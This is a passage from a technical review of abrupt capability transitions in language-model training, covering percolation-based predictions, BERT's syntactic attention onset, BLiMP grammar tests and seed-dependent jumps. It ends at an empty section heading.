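The test of percolation is how large the delay is, because a simpler explanation also predicts a delay. The largest language has 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so each descriptor appears 2.6 times less often. A model that just had to see every descriptor a fixed number of times would need 2.6 times as many steps, whereas percolation predicts about 1.6 (√2.6) times as many.

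### Lining up the curves

To measure the delay, Lubana and colleagues used a method from physics called curve collapse. Suppose the transition point t_c follows a power law,

t_c = c·|K|^α,

where c is the same for every language. If we divide the number of steps by |K|^α before plotting, the transition lands at c on every curve. We can then try different values of α and see which one lines the curves up.

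For example, suppose the score bends at step 8,000 for a language with 16,000 properties and at step 12,000 for one with 36,000. Dividing the step by √|K| puts both bends at about 63, so α = 0.5 works. Dividing by |K| itself (α = 1) fails to align them, since the bends fall at 0.50 and 0.33.

Lubana and colleagues report these exponents. "Rank" is the position of the correct descriptor in the model's list of most probable words, divided by the number of properties.

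| Task and score | Standard language | 1,800 entities | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation: descriptive type check | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation: average probability, loss and rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: exact match and per-token accuracy | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: average probability | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unscrambling: rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

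Free generation matches the prediction in all three settings. The early rise in the same scores, at around step 1,000, doesn't depend on the number of properties, so dividing by √|K| separates the early parts of the curves while aligning the later parts. This is expected if the early rise comes from learning grammar and only the later one comes from learning about descriptors.

### Rescaling the vertical axis

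Some of the collapses also involve stretching the vertical axis. Percolation theory predicts the size of the largest cluster, but Lubana and colleagues had no easy way to measure such a cluster inside a transformer. They instead used scores that should rise with cluster size, but these scores can also depend on the number of properties for unrelated reasons. For example, a model that has learned a class perfectly gives each of the class's properties a probability of 10/|K|, so the average probability falls as |K| grows even though the model is just as good. Dividing the score by a suitable power of |K| corrects for this.

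The correction is reasonable, but it makes the test weaker. On a log-log plot, dividing the steps by a constant shifts a curve left, and dividing the score by a constant shifts it down. If the curve is a rising straight line, the downward shift can exactly cancel the leftward one. The long climb in the descriptive type check is roughly straight, so almost any α would line up the climbs if β, the power used on the vertical axis, could also change. Only the bend at the start of the climb can determine α, and it is gentle, so it constrains α only weakly.

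This ambiguity appears in the results for average probability in free generation. Lubana and colleagues say that an exponent between 0.5 and 1 gives the best collapse when the vertical axis is rescaled. They choose 0.5 because it aligns the transition points better in a second plot, where the vertical axis is not rescaled.

### Why does unscrambling take so much longer?

With an exponent of 1.5, the jump comes 4.2 times later in the largest language than in the smallest. This delay is far longer than percolation predicts, and also longer than the 2.6-fold delay we'd expect from rarer descriptors alone.

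This exponent has better support than the 0.5. For descriptive sentences, Lubana and colleagues also fitted a power law to the transition points from their two-line fits and got an exponent of 1.4. They didn't do the same for free generation because they found it hard to define a suitable fit.

They have no explanation for the exponent of 1.5. They suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with other things the model is learning, partly because the exponent rises to about 2 when the number of entities doubles. The exponent of 0.5 for rank suggests that a model could first learn which class the missing descriptor belongs to, which would move the right word up its list, and only much later learn to pick out the exact word from the scrambled input. Percolation might then describe only the first change.

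The difference between the exponents also matters for the claim that several abilities improve together. Suppose that in the standard language, with 18,000 properties, the descriptive type check and the unscrambling of descriptive sentences both start to rise at step 10,000. The two exponents then imply the following:

| Properties | Type check starts to rise | Unscrambling starts to rise |
|---|---|---|
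| 14,800 | 9,100 | 7,500 |
| 18,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 38,800 | 14,700 | 31,600 |

In the smallest language, the model would learn to unscramble descriptive sentences before it learned which descriptions suit which entities. If unscrambling lags slightly in the standard language, as Lubana and colleagues report, the order might not reverse, but the gap between the two would still grow from almost nothing to many thousands of steps. Scores that rise together in one language but separately in another probably don't have the same cause.

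The loss curves support the same conclusion. According to their captions, the second change of slope on unscrambling and conditional generation coincides with the moment when the type check starts to improve. That change falls between steps 1,000 and 7,000 depending on the number of properties, and an exponent of 2 would produce this sevenfold range. The type check has an exponent of 0.5, so its starting point should move by a factor of only 1.6. The two therefore can't match across the whole sweep, although the captions are rough.

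### Could the data distinguish 0.5 from other exponents?

A range of 2.6 is narrow for measuring a power law. An exponent of 0.5 predicts a shift of only 2 to 5% between neighbouring languages in the sweep, and the curves are averages over three seeds.

Suppose the transition point in each of the 16 languages has an error of about 20%, which seems optimistic for a gentle bend on a logarithmic axis. Fitting a power law to the 16 points would then give an exponent with a standard error of about 0.16, so a result of 0.5 would be compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.8. This would rule out the 1.5 found for unscrambling, and probably 1, but not the two-thirds expected of a model that can follow chains of only three links. Lubana and colleagues don't give an uncertainty for the 0.5, and describe the overall agreement with their theory as a "strong qualitative match".

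Power laws of this kind also have other explanations. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studied how transformers learn to concentrate their attention on a few tokens, using a simplified model and small transformers trained on a variant of linear regression. The time at which this attention pattern emerged followed power laws that depended on the structure of the task, with no percolation involved. To support percolation, an experiment therefore has to find the exponent that percolation predicts, not just any power law.

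### The threshold comes far too early

The percolation model also implies a specific number of steps before the transition, which Lubana and colleagues don't compare with their results. If the language model learns each pair from a single sentence, the transition should come at about step 126, when training reaches the threshold of about 4,025 pairs. The observed transition comes at about step 10,000, after roughly 80 times as many steps.

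By step 1,000, the model has trained on about 30,000 different pairs, more than seven times the threshold, and about 80% of all valid pairs already have both words in the large cluster. Yet the descriptive type check is still at about 11%, barely above chance. By step 10,000, about 200 three-link chains connect the two words of an average valid pair that never occurs in training. The training text therefore contained the information needed to generalise long before the model used it.

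Counting a link only after four sightings of the pair closes most of the gap, but it also raises the exponent. As the number of properties grows, each pair becomes rarer, and waiting for a fourth sighting takes disproportionately longer. If a link needs R sightings, the exponent is roughly 1 − 1/(2R). The table gives more exact values, which allow for repeated pairs:

| Assumption | Predicted step, standard language | Exponent | Delay across the sweep |
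|---|---|---|---|
| One sighting, chains of any length | 126 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| One sighting, chains of up to three links | 990 | 0.65 | 1.9 times |
| Two sightings, chains of any length | 1,500 | 0.73 | 2.0 times |
| Four sightings, chains of any length | 7,300 | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
| Five sightings, chains of any length | 11,100 | 0.87 | 2.3 times |
| **Reported for the descriptive type check** | **about 10,000** | **0.5** | **1.6 times** |

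None of these versions gets both the timing and the exponent right. The version with the correct exponent predicts the jump 80 times too early, and the versions with roughly the correct timing have an exponent of about 0.85. The printed grammar produces more descriptors than Lubana and colleagues assume, so the model would need eight or nine sightings to put the threshold at step 10,000, which raises the exponent slightly further from the correct value.

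The theory can fit both numbers if each sighting has a one in 80 chance of creating a permanent link, regardless of how often the model has seen the pair before. The number of links then grows in proportion to the number of steps, as Lubana and colleagues assume, but 80 times more slowly. The threshold moves to step 10,000 and the exponent stays at 0.5. But nothing in the theory explains the one in 80 chance, and the assumption is an odd description of training, in which every sighting changes the parameters a little and repeated sightings add up.

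The true exponent might also be higher than 0.5. The sweep was so narrow that 0.85 is only just outside the range that seems compatible with the data. Or the delay might come from something other than the network of pairs, such as the time attention heads take to learn to pass information from the subject to the descriptor. In that case the percolation model would predict when the text first contains enough information, but not when the language model learns from it.

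Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between the information in the data and what a model learns from it. They trained GPT-2 models to combine two random lookup tables. The first two tokens, the opening, determine a hidden value, which combines with the third token to determine the answer. Openings with the same hidden value are interchangeable. A model can discover this when two openings appear with the same third token and the same answer, which Chang and colleagues treat as evidence that one opening can replace the other. Chains of such replacements connect new inputs to inputs in the training set, much as chains of shared words connect a lawyer to "stoic".

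With 50 different tokens, 5,000 training examples were enough to connect every test question to the training set, if a single shared context counted as evidence, but in practice this wasn't enough. Even with 10,000 examples, the models learned questions with little evidence much more slowly than those with more. Their accuracy stayed at chance (2%) on questions that no chain connected to the training set.

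This supports the idea that connection is necessary but not sufficient, though the details differ. The models went through a fixed dataset up to 50,000 times, so they were not learning online. And Chang and colleagues counted the different contexts that two openings share, which is closer to requiring several chains between two words than to requiring several occurrences of one pair.

### Experiments that would be more decisive

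The most obvious improvement is to vary the number of properties over a wider range. Over a hundredfold range, the predicted delay is tenfold with an exponent of 0.5 and fiftyfold with an exponent of 0.85. Those should be easy to tell apart even if the transition point is blurry.

The formula also predicts that going from 900 to 1,800 entities should delay the transition by a factor of 1.4 at every number of properties. Lubana and colleagues trained models in both settings, but they report the exponent within each setting, not the delay between them. Changing from ten classes to two should not move the transition point, because the thresholds of the separate classes add up to the same total. They have runs that could check this as well, though the transition is harder to see with only two classes.

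A third experiment would help to separate the explanations in the table. It would halve the share of valid pairs that the training text uses, from 15% to 7.5%. This would barely change the percolation threshold, so the transition shouldn't move if the model needs to see each pair only once. But each remaining pair would appear twice as often, so if the model needs to see each pair four times, the predicted transition would come earlier, at about step 4,500 instead of about step 7,300. That would be surprising, because the model would start generalising sooner despite seeing fewer distinct pairs.

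### Percolation in other theories of learning

Several other papers use the same mathematics, mostly to explain why abilities might appear suddenly rather than to predict a measured transition point. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), the nodes are skills, and two skills are linked if the model can combine them. A model can do a complex task if paths connect all the skills the task requires. This is true whenever those skills all lie in the giant component, the large cluster that exists above the threshold.

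In a large random network where each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the giant component satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ).

If c rises from 1.5 to 3, γ rises from 58% to 94%. The chance that all five skills needed for a task are in the giant component is about γ⁵, which rises from 7% to 74%. Requiring several skills at once therefore makes the rise steeper, just as exact-match scoring makes a gradual improvement in per-token accuracy look sudden. The paper treats overall accuracy as a weighted average of such curves.

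*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) also analyzes when a giant component forms, but among the skills that a model has already learned. In one case, this component forms only when R, which measures the amount of training, passes about 1.5. In another, where individual skills are harder to learn, the model learns many of them at a single threshold, and a giant component containing nearly all the skills appears at the same point. In this second case, the sudden change comes from how the skills are learned and produces the connected network. Observing only a jump and a connected network in an experiment wouldn't show which case had occurred.

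Both theories are hard to test on real text because nobody has a list of the skills behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* also gives a looser version, in which a capability appears if and only if a network of learned regularities percolates. If "learned" means only that each link has appeared in the training text, the artificial language is a counterexample, because its network percolates thousands of steps before the capability appears. If "learned" means that the model has absorbed the links, the looser version may be true, but predicting when the capability will appear would require a separate theory of how quickly models absorb links.

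*From Approximation to Emergence* treats a simplified model of in-context learning as a cleaner example of a predictable transition. The model solves linear regression problems from examples in its input. It memorises its training problems when there are few different ones, and learns to solve new problems when there are many. The theory describes this change as the number of input dimensions d becomes very large, with the number of different problems growing in proportion to d and the number of training sequences in proportion to d².

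A transition can also occur as a prompt gets longer, with no further training. *ICLR* (2025), whose title is short for in-context learning of representations, tested how well a model follows the links of a network that appears only in its input. For hexagonal networks, accuracy began to climb after a certain amount of context. This transition point, located by fitting connected straight lines, grew as a power law in the number of nodes. The networks had 48 to 286 nodes, and this sixfold range makes the power law easier to check than in the sweep of properties. But the paper does not establish how the model forms its representation of the network.

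The most recent work uses percolation to generate data rather than to explain a jump. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, wanted artificial data for testing methods that look inside neural networks. They imagine filling each site of a high-dimensional grid at random, with probability equal to the percolation threshold. The filled sites are the data points. At the threshold, they form clusters of all sizes, and the number of clusters of size s falls off as s^(−5/2). Brill's earlier paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), used similar clusters to derive how a model's error should fall as it gets more data.

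Brill and Carlson then repeatedly split each cluster into smaller ones, forming a tree of groups and subgroups. Every group has a hidden random number, and a network must predict a value for each data point, which is a scaled sum of the numbers for all the groups that contain it. Brill and Carlson trained small networks on one cluster of 200,000 points and on a larger dataset with many clusters. On the single cluster, the network explained 94% of the variation, the same as a method that looks up the nearest known data point, while a linear method explained 51%.

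They also tested whether a simple linear formula could recover the hidden numbers from the network's internal activity. The formula was more accurate with the internal activity than with the raw input, which suggests that the network had learned something about the groups. The advantage was smaller for large groups, whose numbers are probably easier to read directly from the input. They found no sign that the network worked through the family tree layer by layer. Brill and Carlson note that these are only correlations, and that changing the internal activity would be a better test of whether the network uses it.

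This doesn't test the prediction about timing. The data sit at the threshold from the start, so they don't cross it as the network trains, and the task is to predict a number instead of the next token. Each cluster is also a strict tree, with no loops. Brill and Carlson suggest that filling the grid beyond the threshold, where loops appear, could be a way to model overlapping concepts.

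## Do models of human language learn grammar in jumps?

Parsers can't check a model's English as reliably as they check sentences in the artificial language, so researchers use partial measures of grammar. Chen and colleagues used two in their study of BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. One measured the network's internals, and the other measured which sentences it rated as more likely. Both rose abruptly, one soon after the other, while the loss fell steeply. Chen and colleagues then interfered with the first change during training to see whether the second would still happen.

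### Attachment scores and minimal pairs

One way to describe the grammar of a sentence is to attach each word to the word it modifies or completes. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" attaches to "nests", and "nests" attaches to "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in one such relation, so that one head connects adjectives with nouns and another connects verbs with objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measure it in three steps:

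1. For each word i, they find the word that a given head connects with it most strongly. If αᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j, this is the j with the largest value of max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ).
2. For each type of relation, they choose the head that finds the right partner most often.
3. The **unlabelled attachment score** is the share of words for which the chosen head is right, counting all types of relation together.

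They calculated this score on 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents with annotated grammar. The annotations determine which attention head they consult for each word, so a high score means that the attention weights contain grammatical information, but not that BERT uses it.

The second measure is accuracy on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each set covering one pattern of English. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". To score a sentence with BERT, Chen and colleagues mask each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities BERT gives the hidden tokens. BERT gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing scores 50%. With a next-token model, researchers can compare the probabilities of the two sentences directly.

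### Attention changes first

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on books and English Wikipedia with three seeds. The steep fall in the loss lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the fall covered roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper gives 13 million tokens for 100,000 steps, but the batch size implies 13 billion.)

The attachment score rose sharply as the steep fall in loss began, then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply only after the attachment score had spiked. Chen and colleagues call these two turning points the structure onset and the capabilities onset, and located both with the break formula described earlier. Most tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests for which the model receives some extra training, also improved abruptly at the structure onset, but some BLiMP tasks got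 worse.

We would expect this order if BERT needs the specialised heads before it can judge sentences, but the heads could also be a by-product of something else. Among 25 fully trained public BERT models that differ only in their seeds, those with higher attachment scores did no better on BLiMP. (The paper reports R² values of −2821 and −317, which an ordinary straight-line fit can't produce on its own data, so the scatter plots are better evidence.) The lack of correlation doesn't show that the heads are unnecessary, because BERT may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention, and these models may all have had enough.

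### Penalising attention between related words

To test whether the heads matter, Chen and colleagues trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

L = (loss on masked words) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The sum runs over the pairs of words that an automatic parser had attached to each other. For each pair, γ takes the largest attention weight that any head gives in each direction and adds the two together. If λ is positive, the model pays a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. If λ is negative, it gets a reward. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

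| Attention between related words | Loss on masked words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Under the permanent penalty, neither onset clearly appeared, and the model ended seven points lower on BLiMP than the ordinary model. The two scores have standard errors of two and three points, so the gap is about twice its own standard error, a modest margin for three seeds. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical capabilities, but the penalised model still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary one, so syntactic attention can't be necessary for everything BLiMP tests. They acknowledge that the penalised model eventually represents some of the necessary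 information in other ways.

The timing is more persuasive than the final scores. Chen and colleagues moved the structure onset by lifting the penalty at different steps, and the turn in BLiMP accuracy consistently came after it. We would not expect this if the improvement in grammar were unrelated to the attention heads.

Rewarding syntactic attention didn't raise the final BLiMP score, and it made the loss much worse. In those runs, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the attachment score stopped rising. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold, which would also explain why it doesn't predict the scores of the 25 finished models.

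The weakest point is that the penalty may block more than grammar. A verb and its object are often close together and give clues to each other's meaning, so a model that can't attend from "nests" to "builds" also loses a clue about what is being built. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause might be something closely tied to the attention pattern. Applying the same penalty to unrelated words at similar distances would help distinguish these possibilities.

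The experiment also gives some idea of how much the specialised heads reduce the loss. The penalised model's final loss was 0.25 higher than the ordinary model's, which means the ordinary model gives the correct word about 28% more probability on average (geometric mean). That is a substantial difference, but the penalised model still came fairly close, and its loss fell much more gradually. The heads may therefore explain why BERT's loss falls so steeply without accounting for most of what it learns during the fall.

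### A competing way to predict words

Penalised models also had a break in the loss, at around step 6,000, earlier than the structure onset in ordinary training. For a short time, they predicted masked words better than either of the other kinds of model. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT has a second strategy, which competes with syntactic attention and develops sooner when the penalty holds back that attention.

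They think this strategy uses the general content of a long passage and largely ignores word order. To test this, they gave the model short stretches of text of varying length, each with one token masked. The penalised model improved first on the longest stretches and only later on shorter ones. Its attention also depended less on how far away a word was. They also report that its attention weights had higher entropy, which they take as a sign of focus on a few tokens, but higher entropy normally means attention is more spread out.

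The effect of a temporary penalty depended on when it ended:

- **Well before step 6,000:** the structure onset came sooner and was larger than in ordinary training.
- **During the break at around step 6,000:** the model ended up worse on every measure than with any other release time.
- **After the break:** the attachment score never made its sudden jump, but the damage to the other scores was limited.

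Once BERT has gone through the second strategy's transition, it apparently can't go through the syntactic one. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention is a simple solution that BERT adopts too readily, so a short delay lets it learn other useful patterns first.

The benefit of that delay is small. After 100,000 steps, the loss was 0.02 lower than in ordinary training, and the scores on BLiMP and GLUE were practically the same. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps from several release times because it gave the lowest test loss, and choosing the best of several noisy results exaggerates the benefit. In longer runs, the advantages were no longer significant. The interference between the two transitions is better evidence that the strategies compete.

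### Subject–verb agreement in next-token models

Unlike BERT, which predicts masked words from the context on both sides, most of today's models predict the next token, and researchers have since used public checkpoints to follow how such models learn grammar. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks subject–verb agreement, which requires "the dogs run" and not "the dogs runs". The accuracy of Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The similarly sized OLMo-1B improved in a more staggered way, with milestones at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens.

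*Crosscoding Through Time* calls the change in Pythia-1B a phase transition. But the model had trained on 31 times as much text at the second measurement as at the first, so the rise may look less abrupt on a linear axis.

A model could also get many agreement questions right by learning common word sequences. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared language models with n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in the training text. A 1-gram model uses only the frequency of each word. For each of more than 1,400 checkpoints, from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, they fitted a formula that predicted the model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability, and how similar in meaning a word is to its context.

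All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to follow word frequency. The influence of frequency then fell while that of 5-gram probability rose sharply, and finally both stabilized. The formula explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at the height of the first phase, and still explained at least half late in training.

The same phases appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text without a transformer's attention heads. Michaelov and colleagues trained all three designs on the same text in the same order, and the models' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every measured step from step 80 onwards. The phases therefore can't depend on a mechanism found only in transformers. But the phases concern words and short sequences, and Michaelov and colleagues didn't test grammar. A 5-gram model gives "the dogs run" a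 higher probability than "the dogs runs" without a general rule about plural subjects, so some early gains on agreement may come from the second phase.

### Phrases that the model hasn't seen

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) sought to distinguish reliance on familiar phrases from use of a more general rule. They extracted the phrases that decide the answer in each BLiMP pair. For "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", these are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They then searched the training text for these phrases and compared pairs whose phrases occurred there with pairs whose phrases did not.

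The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps (about 10 to 90 million tokens) before it did on the other pairs. When the researchers divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, they didn't get delays this long.

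This is an English counterpart to accepting word pairs that never occur in training. But the delay could come from word frequency rather than memorised phrases. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model should learn agreement sooner for words it sees often. Random groups contain the same mixture of common and rare words, so that comparison can't rule this out. Matching the groups for word frequency would be a better control.

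The models also learned different patterns at different times, while the loss fell smoothly. The gap between the log-probabilities of the good and bad sentences mostly grew with accuracy, so the scoring method doesn't explain the improvement. Attention from the critical word to the word that determines its form increased mainly in a few heads. This increase was strongest in an early layer for agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, and in later layers for agreement between subjects and verbs.

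### How much of grammar improves together?

Muckatira and colleagues chose those five patterns because they needed ones on which they could observe a delay, so the five are not typical of BLiMP. Of the 67 sets, they dropped 19 because the model already averaged at least 70% between steps 100 and 300, and 27 because it never reached 80%. A single average across all 67 would have combined patterns the model learned almost immediately with patterns it hadn't learned by the end.

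The differences persist in finished models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, collects BLiMP results from 25 papers. The median score is above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several patterns that also involve meaning, such as the rules about what "himself" can refer to.

Models learn what a construction means later still. *CxMP* (2026) tests, for example, whether a model infers from "She kicked at the ball" that she may have missed. The OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters reached about 80% on BLiMP after roughly 50 billion tokens and gained only one or two more points after that. Their scores on meaning kept rising gradually until the end of the main stage of training. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) finds that Pythia-12b's accuracy on expressions such as "let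 alone" also peaks much earlier for syntax than for meaning.

In the artificial language, a single grammar controls the form of every sentence, and the model learns most of it within a thousand steps. Models of English seem to learn many patterns at different times. A model could learn any one pattern suddenly, but its average accuracy would jump only if it improved on many patterns at once, as BERT apparently did.

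### Sudden words and gradual syntax

Some abrupt changes in small models are in spelling, not grammar. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, discussed earlier, studies a 3.6-million-parameter model that writes one character at a time and learned from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the model's correctly spelled words began to jump from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The number of different misspelled words peaked at about the same time, then fell sharply. Fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The loss curves showed no corresponding change.

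The way the model generated text may explain this difference. The researchers apparently made it choose the most probable character every time, so a tiny change in probability can switch the output from one spelling to another while the loss barely changes. Even a continuous measure such as word length can then jump, because it is calculated from that output. It is also unclear how much text the model had processed by the time of the jump, because the paper calls the units on the horizontal axis both epochs and steps. An epoch normally means one pass through the training text, which would put the jump after more than 200 passes through the same plays.

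Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed a much larger model, OLMo-2 1B, through the first 36,000 steps of training. This part of the run covers about 76 billion tokens, and the 37 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes, simple classifiers that try to tell two kinds of sentence apart from the network's internal activity:

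| What the probe had to distinguish | Example | First checkpoint at 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive and negative words | "excellent" or "terrible" | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77% |

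Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two as sudden and the last two as gradual. The suggested explanation is that a model can learn a single word's associations from local statistics but must combine several words to learn grammar. This is almost the reverse of the result for BERT, where syntax appeared abruptly.

The contrast between single-word features and grammar is weaker than described. According to Reblitz-Richardson, accuracy on single-word features rose from chance to its plateau within one interval of 1,000 steps. But the reported average for morally loaded words was 59% before training, about 75% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000. That rise took more than one interval and perhaps as many as four, while the gradual rise in grammar took about three to five intervals.

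The order in which the features appeared may also reflect how easy the test sentences were. A classifier given only the set of words in each sentence, with no access to the network, scored 86% on morally loaded words and 59% on grammar. Its scores on the other two sets fell in between, in the same order as in the table. The syntax curve comes from a single seed, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the 77% plateau could be a limit of the probe instead of the model.

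### Why the studies disagree

Checkpoint spacing can explain only part of the disagreement. Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden, but they can't spread a sudden change over several checkpoints. The spacing of 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, may therefore have exaggerated how suddenly the single-word features appeared in OLMo-2, but it can't explain why grammar improved gradually.

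Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide a change completely. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, but its earliest trained checkpoint for the OLMo-2 model is from step 1,000. For Ettin, another family of models, *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* had to use checkpoints 8 to 9 billion tokens apart. Pythia-1B passed 90% on agreement after less than half that many tokens. A similar rise in Ettin would be over by the first checkpoint after the start of training.

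The choice of measure probably matters more. Reblitz-Richardson's grammar test mixes errors in word order, agreement and auxiliary verbs, and the reported accuracy is an average over 16 layers. Combining results this way could hide sudden changes in particular layers or kinds of error. The probe also averages the network's activity over all the words in a sentence. This discards the words' positions, which makes it especially hard to distinguish sentences that differ only in word order.

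We also can't assume that a probe and a test of sentence preferences measure the same ability. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) finds that, across models, the results of syntax probes don't explain performance on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues' attachment score differs from both, since it measures how well single attention heads track single syntactic relations. A network that spread the same information over many heads would score badly on it.

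That leaves the models and how they were trained. BERT's loss fell in one steep drop after a slow period, whereas Muckatira and colleagues' next-token models improved on grammar while their loss fell smoothly. BERT processes more than 130,000 tokens per step but predicts only the 15% that are masked, so each step gives it about 20,000 predictions to learn from. Its learning rate was also a tenth of the 60-million-parameter model's. Chen and colleagues mention that the abrupt changes might disappear with a better architecture or better training settings.

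The timing suggests that a lack of text didn't delay BERT's transition. BERT had processed 1.3 billion tokens by step 10,000, well before the transition, while Muckatira and colleagues' models learned several kinds of agreement from less than a sixth of that. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that GPT-BERT, which combines masked-word and next-token training, scored 81% on BLiMP with a corpus of only 10 million words. Chen and colleagues' BERT reached 74% after processing 13 billion tokens. Models trained on small corpora usually process them many times, so the corpus size and the token count aren't directly comparable, but GPT-BERT's score shows that a small amount of text contains enough information to learn much of what BLiMP tests.

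Michaelov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the timing of their phases. The models that processed about half a million tokens per step generally entered each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which processed about two million, so they needed less than a quarter as much text. The training texts and settings also differed, so batch size may not be the cause, but the amount of data alone clearly didn't determine when the phases began. In BERT's case, the delay may come from the time attention heads take to find a useful pattern, even long after the model has seen enough examples of it.

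## What else could cause a sudden jump?

A score can jump for reasons other than the model learning a rule that several tasks share. The random starting condition may determine whether a training run learns a skill at all. Attention heads may take a long time to start attending to the few tokens that matter. Or a task may require several skills, so the model fails at it until it learns the last one. These causes can operate together and alongside the learning of a shared rule, but each should make the jump respond differently when researchers change the data, the network or the seed.

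### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Suppose researchers train models of four sizes, and the chance that a model learns some skill rises with size, from 30% to 45%, 55% and 70%. The average score over many runs climbs steadily. But the most common outcome switches from failure to success between the second size and the third, and researchers who train only one model per size will often see a jump.

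Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern by training hundreds of small transformers that differed only in size and random seed. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each size, the scores at many sizes fell into a high group and a low group, with little in between. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where a successful group appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret that step as marking the minimum capacity for the task.

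Their grammar experiment is closer to testing whether a model learns a language's rules. The models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which here produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The data also contained statements that the models only had to copy. The researchers varied how many of these statements had a clause in the middle, a structure that favours the correct rule.

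When 10% of the copied statements had this structure, the 80 runs split between scores close to 0% and scores of 80 to 100% on questions that separate the two rules. Even when all the copied statements had it, some runs learned the wrong rule. The results also depended on model size. When the proportion was 90%, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, apparently without applying either rule consistently, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%.

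The loss also splits into groups, so strict scoring doesn't explain the result. But smoothly changing odds explain the grammar experiment less well than the addition experiment. The average over all 80 runs jumped from near 0% to about 80% at the 10% mixture, so the odds of success must have changed steeply between neighbouring mixtures.

Data-scaling curves compare separately trained models, so differences between seeds could cause a jump. Checkpoints from a single run share one seed, so these differences can't cause a jump within that run, though they can affect when it happens or whether it happens at all. Lubana and colleagues followed each run through training, so their main result avoids this problem, but their estimates of timing are less secure because they rest on three seeds. If a fifth of all runs never learned the grammar, three runs would still all learn it about half the time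 (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). However widely the transition points are spread, a fourth run's transition point has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three.

The sweep of 16 languages is more reassuring. It contains up to 48 runs, with three seeds per language, and grammaticality rose at about the same step in every language. A run that never learned the grammar would have lowered its language's average by about a third, so such runs are probably rare. We can be less sure about the descriptive type constraints, where the bend is gentle enough that averaging could hide one late run.

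### Waiting for attention to find the right token

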